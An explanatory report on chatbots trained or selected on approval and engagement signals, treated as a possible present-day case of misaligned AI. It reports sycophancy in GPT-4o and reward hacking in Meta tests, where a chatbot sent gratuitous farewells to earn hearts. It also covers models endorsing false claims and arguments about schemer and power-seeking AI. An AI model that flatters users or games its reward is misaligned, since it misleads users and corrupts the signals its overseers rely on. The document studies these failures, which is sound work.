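# Engagement-optimized chatbots as a present-day case of misaligned AI

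## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An engagement-optimized chatbot is one whose developer trains it, or chooses between versions of it, partly on signs that people like it and come back. These signs include thumbs-up ratings, users' choices between two answers, messages sent and days active. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-documented case. Companion chatbots, which companies offer for friendship, romance or emotional support, also raise the question of misalignment.

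Since 2025 some researchers and critics have described engagement-optimized chatbots as misaligned AI that is already in use. A system is misaligned when its behaviour systematically serves something other than the goal it should serve, which for these critics is the user's own interest. Others see an ordinary product defect, or a conflict between seller and customer of a kind that markets and courts have handled before. The disagreement matters beyond chatbots because alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had predicted a broadly similar failure in much more capable systems. The way companies, users and governments respond to flattering chatbots may be evidence of how they behave when that failure happens, but it could mislead if the chatbots merely resemble the failure and are not an early instance of it.

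### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given one exam question, it may well produce another, because exam papers list one question after another. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example conversations with good answers. These answers come from human writers or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

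Imitation carries a model only as far as its examples, so developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe it. No company can put a human in front of every response that a training run produces. The usual method therefore trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a number r, and developers fit it so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is

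P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises A's chance to about 73%. The chatbot then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot's responses differ greatly from those of the fine-tuned model, because a reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data.

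The score in this loop records what raters preferred, so it reflects truth or benefit to the user only as far as raters noticed and rewarded them. In practice, developers combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and fit with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The weight on each signal shapes the model's resulting behaviour.

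User reactions also influence development after training. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares versions of the product on different groups of users, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Even if a company never trains a model on a usage metric, it can still select for that metric by launching the version that scores best on it.

### Goodhart's law

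The standard explanation of how such a process goes wrong is Goodhart's law. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary data tended to break down once the authorities used them to steer the economy. The popular form of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Machine-learning researchers apply it to any proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of the goal it stands for.

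Suppose, as a toy example, that a rater's score for a response is s = q + f, where q is how well the response serves the user and f is the pleasure of hearing agreement. Across ordinary responses s and q rise together, so s is a fair guide to quality. But training raises s through whichever part is easier to raise. Early on that is mostly q, because there are plenty of wrong or useless answers to fix. Once those gains become hard to find, f is easier to raise. If agreement also means withholding a correction, raising f lowers q, and the score keeps climbing while the user gets worse service. This decline may not happen if f can't rise much or if another reward signal penalizes it, and only measurement can show how far it goes in a real chatbot.

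Anderson and colleagues attribute the use of a proxy to the credit-assignment problem in reinforcement learning. The outcomes that matter in personal advice, such as less regret or better relationships, arrive weeks later, and the company mostly can't observe them. Ratings are immediate and frequent, so training tends to rely on them instead.

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) also formalizes the difference between pleasing users and serving them, by comparing a chatbot's engineer with a doctor. The engineer looks for the policy that maximizes E[S(A, Q)], where S is the utility a user gets from answer A to prompt Q. The doctor uses information about the patient to choose the treatment that leads to the best outcome for the patient. The two optimization problems have the same form but different objectives, and solving the engineer's does not solve the doctor's. For example,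 a system built to satisfy the person asking may change its medical recommendation depending on who that is. The paper cites evidence that this happens when clinicians and insurance agents ask.

### Engagement, approval and sycophancy

The rest of the argument depends on distinguishing engagement, approval signals and sycophancy, which public discussion tends to conflate. Engagement is measured use of a product. An approval signal is a user's or rater's expressed liking of a response. Sycophancy is the behavior of agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Anderson and colleagues similarly define it as "unjustified agreement or endorsement", so a chatbot that comforts someone without endorsing their plan is not necessarily sycophantic.

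Each can occur without the others. A user may give a thumbs-up to a short, correct answer and then stay away for a week. A chatbot can prolong a conversation without flattery, for instance by ending each response with a teaser for something else it could do. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke observed GPT-5 doing this. Heavy flattery can also put people off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called one version of his company's model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as reported in Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025).

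A developer can therefore produce a flattering model without ever training on time spent. The version that annoyed Altman was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI listed among the likely causes a new reward signal built from thumbs ratings, which measure approval. It did not report any reward for longer sessions. Goedecke notes that users had already been mocking OpenAI's models for flattery for months, when the company had not yet used thumbs data in reinforcement learning. He traces the earlier flattery to raters' preferences and to arena benchmarks, public rankings in which people pick the anonymous response they like better. His essay discusses time spent mainly as something he fears companies will optimize next.

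Some developers optimize for return visits. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a system that predicts which candidate versions of a chatbot are worth testing in a live experiment. Its measure of success is whether a user returns within six hours. The paper says this "is not user welfare" and warns that the system could discard a version that would have helped people.

Chat logs from troubled users offer tentative evidence on whether flattery and attachment actually keep users engaged. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation in an unusual group, and people who are already attached may both write such messages and stay longer.

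Sycophancy may be more than one behavior. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* reports a study from October 2026 in which four researchers found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement, and could turn each up or down without changing the others much. If the result holds for commercial chatbots, a company could remove a chatbot's flattery without reducing its agreement with users' errors.

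### Where the idea came from

Recommender systems, which pick the next video, post or song, were the first large example of a gap between how much people use a service and how much they benefit from it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) illustrates this gap with a listener who wants calm music for work. The service gains, for example through advertising, when the listener plays more songs before stopping to choose again. If livelier songs keep the listener playing longer, the service profits from a playlist that suits this listener less. The listener can try to steer the system by choosing more deliberately, but that becomes harder when many other users want livelier songs, because their behaviour sets the default.

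The worry about approval-seeking models developed separately, in writing about AI systems that did not yet exist. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a fortune and must hire an adult to manage it. Some applicants are saints, but others are "sycophants", who seek the child's short-term approval, or "schemers", who interview well to further their own aims, and the child cannot easily tell them apart. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) described a longer chain of events for future models trained with RLHF. In this account, a faulty reward leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. The hacking becomes more deliberate as models come to understand their own situation, and training may then instil broad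 goals that lead to power-seeking. Both works are old for this field, and they present arguments rather than empirical findings.

In 2023, Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published a study that measured sycophancy. El País (Uruguay)'s *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* reports that five AI assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it and colder feedback on the same argument when the user claimed not to. Raters sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one. Those assistants are long out of date, so the study shows that the tendency appeared early but is weak evidence of how strong it is in current models.

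These lines of thought came together in 2025. Many people called the GPT-4o update one of the first big alignment problems to reach a product, according to the newsletter jasmi.news. In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that social media feeds are "an example of misaligned AI" because they serve short-term preferences by overriding long-term ones. He added that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the example helpful but potentially misleading in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, on his blog thezvi. He wrote that the feeds are "clearly aligned to the companies" running them, so alignment in Altman's sense has to mean alignment with the user's longer-term interests. Mowshowitz also quoted the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was more concerned that developers would be unable to align a superintelligence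 with any goal at all, and thought the feeds gave the wrong impression of the problem.

### The claim in five premises

The case for treating chatbots as misaligned AI rests on five premises, each open to its own test.

1. Companies train chatbots, or select between versions of them, on approval signals and engagement.
2. These measures depart from users' interests in a systematic way, beyond random error.
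3. Optimization exploits the departure: it pushes models toward responses that raise the measure without serving the user.
4. The resulting behaviour reached the public and did harm.
5. This is the same kind of failure that alignment researchers fear in more capable systems.

Company documents can confirm or refute the premise about training and selection. Experiments can test whether what users approve of differs from what benefits them, and whether more optimization widens that gap. The premise about harm needs evidence that the chatbot's behaviour made people worse off; records of people in distress who used one are not enough. A reader can accept these premises and still reject the last one, which depends on what counts as the same kind.

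Supporters of the claim focus on the mechanism. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes the general fear that a powerful system will optimize a misspecified objective and so come into conflict with human welfare. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) classes the GPT-4o episode as reward hacking, and Mowshowitz, in Semafor's report, saw a path toward "increasingly misaligned models" that would become harder to catch. A forum post, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026), goes further by grouping GPT-4o's flattery with the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It argues that in both cases the company applied optimization pressure until it got the surface behaviour it wanted. The post is a quick polemic, and its author later told readers to discount most of it.

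### The rival view

Critics of the claim can accept nearly every fact of the GPT-4o episode. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributed the behaviour to "lapses in quality control". On that reading, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, released a bad version, heard about it from users and withdrew it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. The model did not hide the fault or resist the repair, and those are the behaviours that make the feared future systems dangerous.

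A second group of critics blames business decisions. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, argues that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies chose to make them so for profit. jasmi.news calls sycophancy an alignment problem "but not at the model level", since OpenAI could make the model less obsequious and eventually did; safety interests had diverged from product goals. If they are right, the remedies would be the familiar ones of consumer protection and competition, along with better engineering. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes one engineering example, a deployed system whose training weighs therapeutic signals alongside relational ones so that retention, the share of users who return, earns no reward on its own. The paper acknowledges that the same method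 would also serve an unconstrained engagement objective.

These two replies conflict, because a defect is something the company did not want, while a commercial choice is something it wanted or at least profited from. Fortune (2025) reported that the flattery went against OpenAI's own goals for the model, which fits the defect reading. But that reading does not easily explain why sycophancy persisted, since Georgetown Law describes it as an industry-wide problem both before the April update and after its withdrawal. The commercial reading fits the persistence better, but accepting it means accepting the starting point of the original claim, that a company that rewards what sells has picked a proxy. Whatever the company's motive, it takes evidence to establish whether that proxy departs from users' interests, whether optimization exploits the departure, and whether harm followed.

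The two sides disagree most about the fifth premise, and so about whether correction will keep working. The rival view relies on the fact that people noticed GPT-4o's flattery. Goedecke suspects they noticed because the model was bad at it and flattered too heavily, at least for engineers who knew AI well. A subtler model might have received higher ratings and no complaints.

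## How approval and usage data enter training

Meta has published the most detailed accounts of how a company trains chatbots on approval and engagement. They cover Meta AI, its general assistant, and the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Chai Research, a small company whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters, published similar experiments earlier. The evidence points to six channels through which the tastes of raters or users reach a chatbot:

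1. Raters compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
2. Users react to responses, for example with a heart emoji, and a reward model learns to predict the reactions.
3. Predictors of user behaviour, such as whether someone will reply, help to pick the examples for further training.
4. A/B tests decide which version the company ships.
5. An automated judge, itself a language model, scores responses against a written rubric.
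6. The chatbot receives a profile of the user, or past conversations, along with each new question.

A/B tests and user profiles do not alter a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but they do change the responses people receive.

### Raters' comparisons

A reward model learns raters' choices by minimizing a loss. If a rater prefers response y_c to y_r for a prompt x, and r is the reward model's score, the loss is

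L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The σ term is the preference formula from the previous section, applied to the response the rater chose. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. Which responses learn to score highly therefore depends on what the company asks raters to judge.

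*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used this loss for Meta's character chatbots. Trained annotators either read existing conversations or chatted with a character, then ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were. These rankings supplied the project's main reward. Engagement can therefore become a training target before any user has reacted.

The annotators' shared taste was fairly weak. In one experiment, three of them judged each pair. Training raised the reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy stayed at about 59% on single annotators' votes.

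Researchers often trace sycophancy to this channel, reasoning that raters like agreement and so training rewards it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets of human choices. A language model then graded how much each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

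| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful response | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on an open platform | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gap is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share. Raters leaned slightly towards agreement in all three datasets, but ties were the most common result in each.

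Much of the lean toward agreement was also justified. When the user had made a valid factual claim, so that agreeing was correct, the gap was above 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The datasets diverge on invalid claims. When those claims were about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The raters were different people, and the organizers framed the task differently for each group, so a company has some control over how much its raters reward flattery.

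These results weaken the simple account but do not rule out the channel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the choices without training a model on them. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. The study examined only choices between responses, so the gaps do not show what happens when the signal is a heart or a return visit.

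### Users' reactions as a reward

Raters follow a company's guidelines, but everyday users may want something else. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for training a Meta model directly on users' reactions. They describe the reactions as practical proxies and do not claim to optimize satisfaction itself.

The team first had to choose a signal. Meta AI users could mark a response with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, or with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team compared each signal on a user's first day with retention, defined as being active between 8 and 14 days later. A rise of ten percentage points in the heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% higher odds for the same rise in thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already like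 a product may both give hearts and come back. Still, the team chose its approval signal partly because it tracked engagement.

The next step was a reward model called P[Love], which estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time and useless. The team therefore built a set of one million examples in which hearts made up 10%. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label s equal to 1 for a heart and 0 otherwise. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters learned to output a probability p that minimizes

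−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)].

Given two responses from later conversations, one that received a heart and one that did not, P[Love] ranked them correctly about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. It gave high scores to warm, emotional language and to farewells. It also marked down some proper refusals of unsafe requests, since people rarely send a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

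They combined the rewards as a weighted sum:

R = w_help · R_help + w_safe · R_safe + w_love · R_love.

R_love comes from P[Love], and the helpfulness and safety rewards come from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on Love. Each reward applied only to its own set of prompts, so responses to prompts in the Love set received no reward for helpfulness. The team then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

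| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The absolute gains are small because hearts are rare. Per 100,000 messages, the baseline received about 100 hearts, the moderate version 110 and the aggressive version 128. The 9.7% rise is also statistically fragile, because its significance test (p = 0.034) treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

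Helpfulness fell further as the weight on Love increased. A reward model's scores have meaning only as differences, which the preference formula converts into how often raters would choose one answer over another. If the 0.25-point drop held on a typical prompt, raters would choose the baseline's answer over the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. On prompts written to provoke safety violations, violations rose by about 1.4 points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one.

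Han and colleagues read the responses and found that mainly the tone had changed. The optimized versions' answers were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but were about as long as before. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people are most likely to bring up personal matters.

The aggressive version also began to say goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell turn after turn. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training therefore reinforced the farewell rather than whatever had pleased the user earlier. Both optimized versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

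The chatbot's repeated goodbyes are a clear but mild case of reward hacking in a live product test. Approval and engagement conflict here, because the goodbyes earned hearts but also invited people to leave. A company that wants long conversations therefore has its own reasons to fix the fault, but it would have less commercial reason to look for a hack that earned hearts and kept people talking.

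The team limited the problem by trying several weights and judged the moderate version better balanced. For future work, they suggested a stricter remedy of giving a response Love reward only if its helpfulness score was already high.

### Predicting what users will do next

Chai had experimented with user signals two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from a six-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on novels and other literature, then added a reward model trained on user behavior. Depending on the version, a response counted as good if the user kept talking, did not press the button for an alternative, or gave it enough stars. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. This method, called best-of-N sampling,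 left the chatbot's own weights unchanged.

Conversations grew by up to 70%. A thirty-day test with new users gave a more revealing result, because it measured retention as well:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

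The label that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Chai Research has called retention its "north star metric" and conversation length an approximation that is easier to measure, so the company's usual measure was a weak guide even to its own commercial goal. The experiment did not measure whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues measured whether people stayed, on the assumption that people who find a chatbot captivating enjoy it and stay longer. Their paper still has placeholders where some figures should be. Chai Research says it deployed the method in its product in March 2023.

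Meta used similar predictions to choose training data. Nie and colleagues tried out predictors for five user signals: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept the predictors for replies and for thumbs-up, and used them in a procedure called rejection sampling:

1. Take a prompt from recent user conversations.
2. Have a suitable model write several candidate responses.
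3. Score the candidates with the reward model trained on annotators' rankings, adding the predictors' scores.
4. Keep the best candidate if its score passes a threshold, and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the next chatbot on the responses that remain.

The next chatbot imitates responses that scored well partly because users seemed likely to reply to them. Meta rebuilt the dataset of these responses for each new version.

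The team decided against using these predictors directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor scores long answers above questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common, and the team linked this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well based on the type of use, regardless of the response's quality. Finally, a predictor's output may reflect the user's mood from earlier turns instead of the quality of the latest response.

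Two teams at the same company handled the same kind of signal differently. Han and colleagues included hearts in the reward and used weights to limit their influence, while Nie and colleagues used user signals only to choose examples. The second method applies less pressure because the chatbot cannot keep finding new ways to raise the predictor's score during training, but it still favours whatever the predictor scores highly.

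*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that romantic messages were linked to much longer conversations in the chat logs of troubled users. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience had a similar but weaker link. A predictor of replies might well give both kinds of message high scores, even though they could be unhealthy for users. This is only an inference, and Meta's predictor looks just ten minutes ahead, but a company could check it in its own data.

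### A/B tests that choose the version to ship

Nie and colleagues say their goal was to raise engagement, and they measured success with A/B tests. Starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, they built 15 generations of the character model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between then and April 2025. Each test typically ran for a week, with 10% of users getting the new version and another 10% getting the current one.

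The tests used two measures. Breadth is the average share of periods within the week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once:

depth = Σ S_i / Σ A_i,

where S_i is user i's total engagement and A_i is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Since depth leaves out people who never engaged, a version can raise it by losing its lightest users, which is a good reason to report both. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's average exceeds the old one's. To take an invented example, if users of the old version were active on an average of 2 days out of 7, a breadth lift of 8.8% would bring the average to about 2.18 days.

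Seven of the eight versions after launch increased both the breadth and depth of engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Total engagement with the product also grew over the period, though the team does not credit all of that growth to the model.

These lifts may reflect a better product rather than more flattery. Letting characters generate images on request, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%. Over the same generations, the chatbot also refused fewer harmless requests and became better at following a character's description, with violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8% of responses between the second and eighth versions. But the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the response metrics that the team lists do not include whether the chatbot agreed with false claims. An engagement test alone cannot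 show whether users stayed because the product improved or because it flattered them. By the seventh version, the model's score on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems, had also fallen to 50.5%, from the original Llama model's 68.0%.

The twelfth version of the chatbot failed, even though the reward model scored its responses higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal test traffic, the figure was only 43.7%. In live use, breadth of engagement barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had over-optimized the chatbot, training it to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. It has since treated 65% as the ceiling and 60% as the ideal.

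That ceiling protects engagement from errors in predicting it, but it doesn't protect users who are harmed by more engagement. A version that held those users longer would look like a success on every measure in the test.

The twelfth version also used far more emojis, and a follow-up experiment shows that the reward is not the only source of such habits. The team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could not directly earn reward. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, probably because chatbots copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and those turns already contained emojis. A company that finds an unwanted behaviour after training on approval should therefore check its prompts before attributing the behaviour to users' preferences.

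Approval can also influence a launch before any live test. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier Meta models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts recorded in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, though ten models is a small sample. They proposed using the score to block any version likely to receive fewer hearts, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warned that the score alone would mostly reward a positive tone, and added that signals such as retention are much harder to predict this way.

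Much of Chai's gain in engagement came from selecting among chatbots. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots over thirty days by the share of new users who returned on a given day and by time spent. The most engaging system picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. It outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both measures, without further training of the three models. The podcast and newsletter Latent Space reports that Chai later cut its test cycle from three or four weeks to three or four hours and deployed more than 100 models a week.

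Testing more versions makes this kind of selection stronger. If versions differ at random and a test measures them accurately, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

### Automated judges and their rubrics

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model do the scoring. In Anthropic's character training, for example, according to an account reproduced in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes responses and then ranks them by how well they fit a list of character traits, with no human data. Such a process relies on someone's written idea of a good response rather than directly on users' tastes, but that idea can still favour agreement by accident.

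Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this might happen. They started with 3,602 values drawn from real conversations between people and AI systems, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then wrote a grading rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses to users that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

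For each value the team trained one small Llama model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. Training used a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of candidate responses to each prompt. The judge gives candidate i a reward r_i, and the size of the resulting update depends on

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division can magnify a judge's slight preferences. Suppose four candidates score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72. The last one gets an A of about 1.7, the same as it would if the scores were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If the only difference between four good answers is that one agrees a little more with the user, and the judge slightly prefers it, the agreement can receive a full-sized push.

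After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages, meaning that they failed to challenge claims they should have challenged. The rate for models trained on the opposite values was 36.93%. The 2.95-point difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500.

This effect is the difference between two opposed rubrics. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so emphasizing a value raised the score only about 2 points above ordinary practice. The team chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random produced effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can train sycophancy into a model. It does not measure how often that happens in commercial products, where models are far larger and training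 runs may be longer.

### Memory and user profiles

Many assistants keep notes on their users and insert those notes before each new question. This usage data affects responses at run time, without any training. It produced the largest effect in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

Researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a set of 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophancy. Each message was attributed to an invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Agreement increased in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

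A profile of some other user made little difference, so the increase did not come simply from adding text. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, while a long personal conversation increased it by roughly 2 points, even when it came from a different user. Social content in general seems to make models more agreeable, and a profile that matches the user seems to have a stronger effect. The profile's effect was weaker when the long science conversation came between the profile and the message, with a total increase of 2.42 points.

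The users were synthetic and the messages deliberately provocative, so 6.97 points is not an estimate for everyday use. The grader was also a language model, although it matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases. The result still matters for the argument about training, because a company could remove every approval signal from its rewards and still make its chatbot more sycophantic by adding a memory feature. The profile barely affected at least one model, which suggests that this is avoidable.

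### Documented practice and inference

The documents show that Meta has trained models on heart reactions, tested models on users, and tuned its character chatbots for engagement over many generations. They also show that Chai selected replies and models by predicted or measured engagement. OpenAI has acknowledged using a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in one update to GPT-4o. There is little public information about other companies.

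Character.AI, one of the best-known makers of companion chatbots, promised in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2024) to devote "even more resources to post-training", the stages of training that follow pretraining. In the quoted passage, the company does not name the signals that this training uses. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of both Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, as opaque. It is reasonable to suspect that such companies use engagement data, since they collect it and depend on returning users, but these facts show only that they have the opportunity and motive to do so.

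Other companies disclose that they study user behaviour, but not how they use it in training. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, writes in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* that user behaviour gave it more valuable insights than product metrics did. It noticed that people press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, and concluded that they were trying to create a perfect moment. Chai had treated the same click as a sign of dissatisfaction. The same click can therefore produce opposite training labels, so a list of the signals a company collects does not show what it rewards. Chai's current description of its methods is less specific than its early papers. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists reward models and rejection sampling among its techniques and links better AI to engagement and revenue, but does not give the labels or weights.

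When a company doesn't disclose how it uses approval and usage data, it is safer to infer that it uses the data to choose between model versions than that it trains on the data. Comparing versions on live users is routine in consumer software, but a reward model for hearts or replies takes deliberate effort to build, and the company may never have built one.

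## What happens when a model is optimized for approval

Training can turn the slight lean towards agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among raters into a much stronger one. It makes every higher-scoring response somewhat more common, and if it continues for long enough, a response with a tiny advantage can crowd out the others.

### A small gap under growing pressure

In an invented example, a user describes a weak business plan, and the chatbot can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply gets an average approval of 0.60 and has a value of +1 to the user, while the flattering reply gets 0.66 and has a value of −0.5. Before training, the model flatters 10% of the time. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(approval/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger pressure towards approval.

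This rule is the exact solution to a standard training problem: maximize approval minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from the starting model's. With only two replies, the odds of flattery after training are

(0.1 / 0.9) × exp(0.06 / β).

At β = 0.02 the exponential is about 20, which raises the odds of flattery from 1:9 to more than 2:1.

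| β | Flattering replies | Mean approval | Mean value to the user | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.606 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 23% | 0.614 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 69% | 0.641 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.659 | −0.47 | 2.15 |

Approval rises by about 0.05 in total, while value falls by 1.3. A company that tracked only approval would see slow, steady improvement throughout the decline in value.

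Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Under weak optimization pressure, sycophancy grows if sycophantic replies to users' false beliefs receive a higher average reward than corrections do. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives the highest scores more weight, so a few sycophantic replies with extremely high scores can outweigh a higher average for candid ones. A developer could therefore find that candid replies score higher on average and still train a sycophantic model.

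The starting model also matters. If the one in the example flattered only once in a thousand replies, the same training at β = 0.01 would raise its rate of flattery to about 29% instead of 98%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify in a model that holds to its own answers whatever the user believes. They also stress that optimization cannot create the bias, which must already be present in the reward. In their experiments such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

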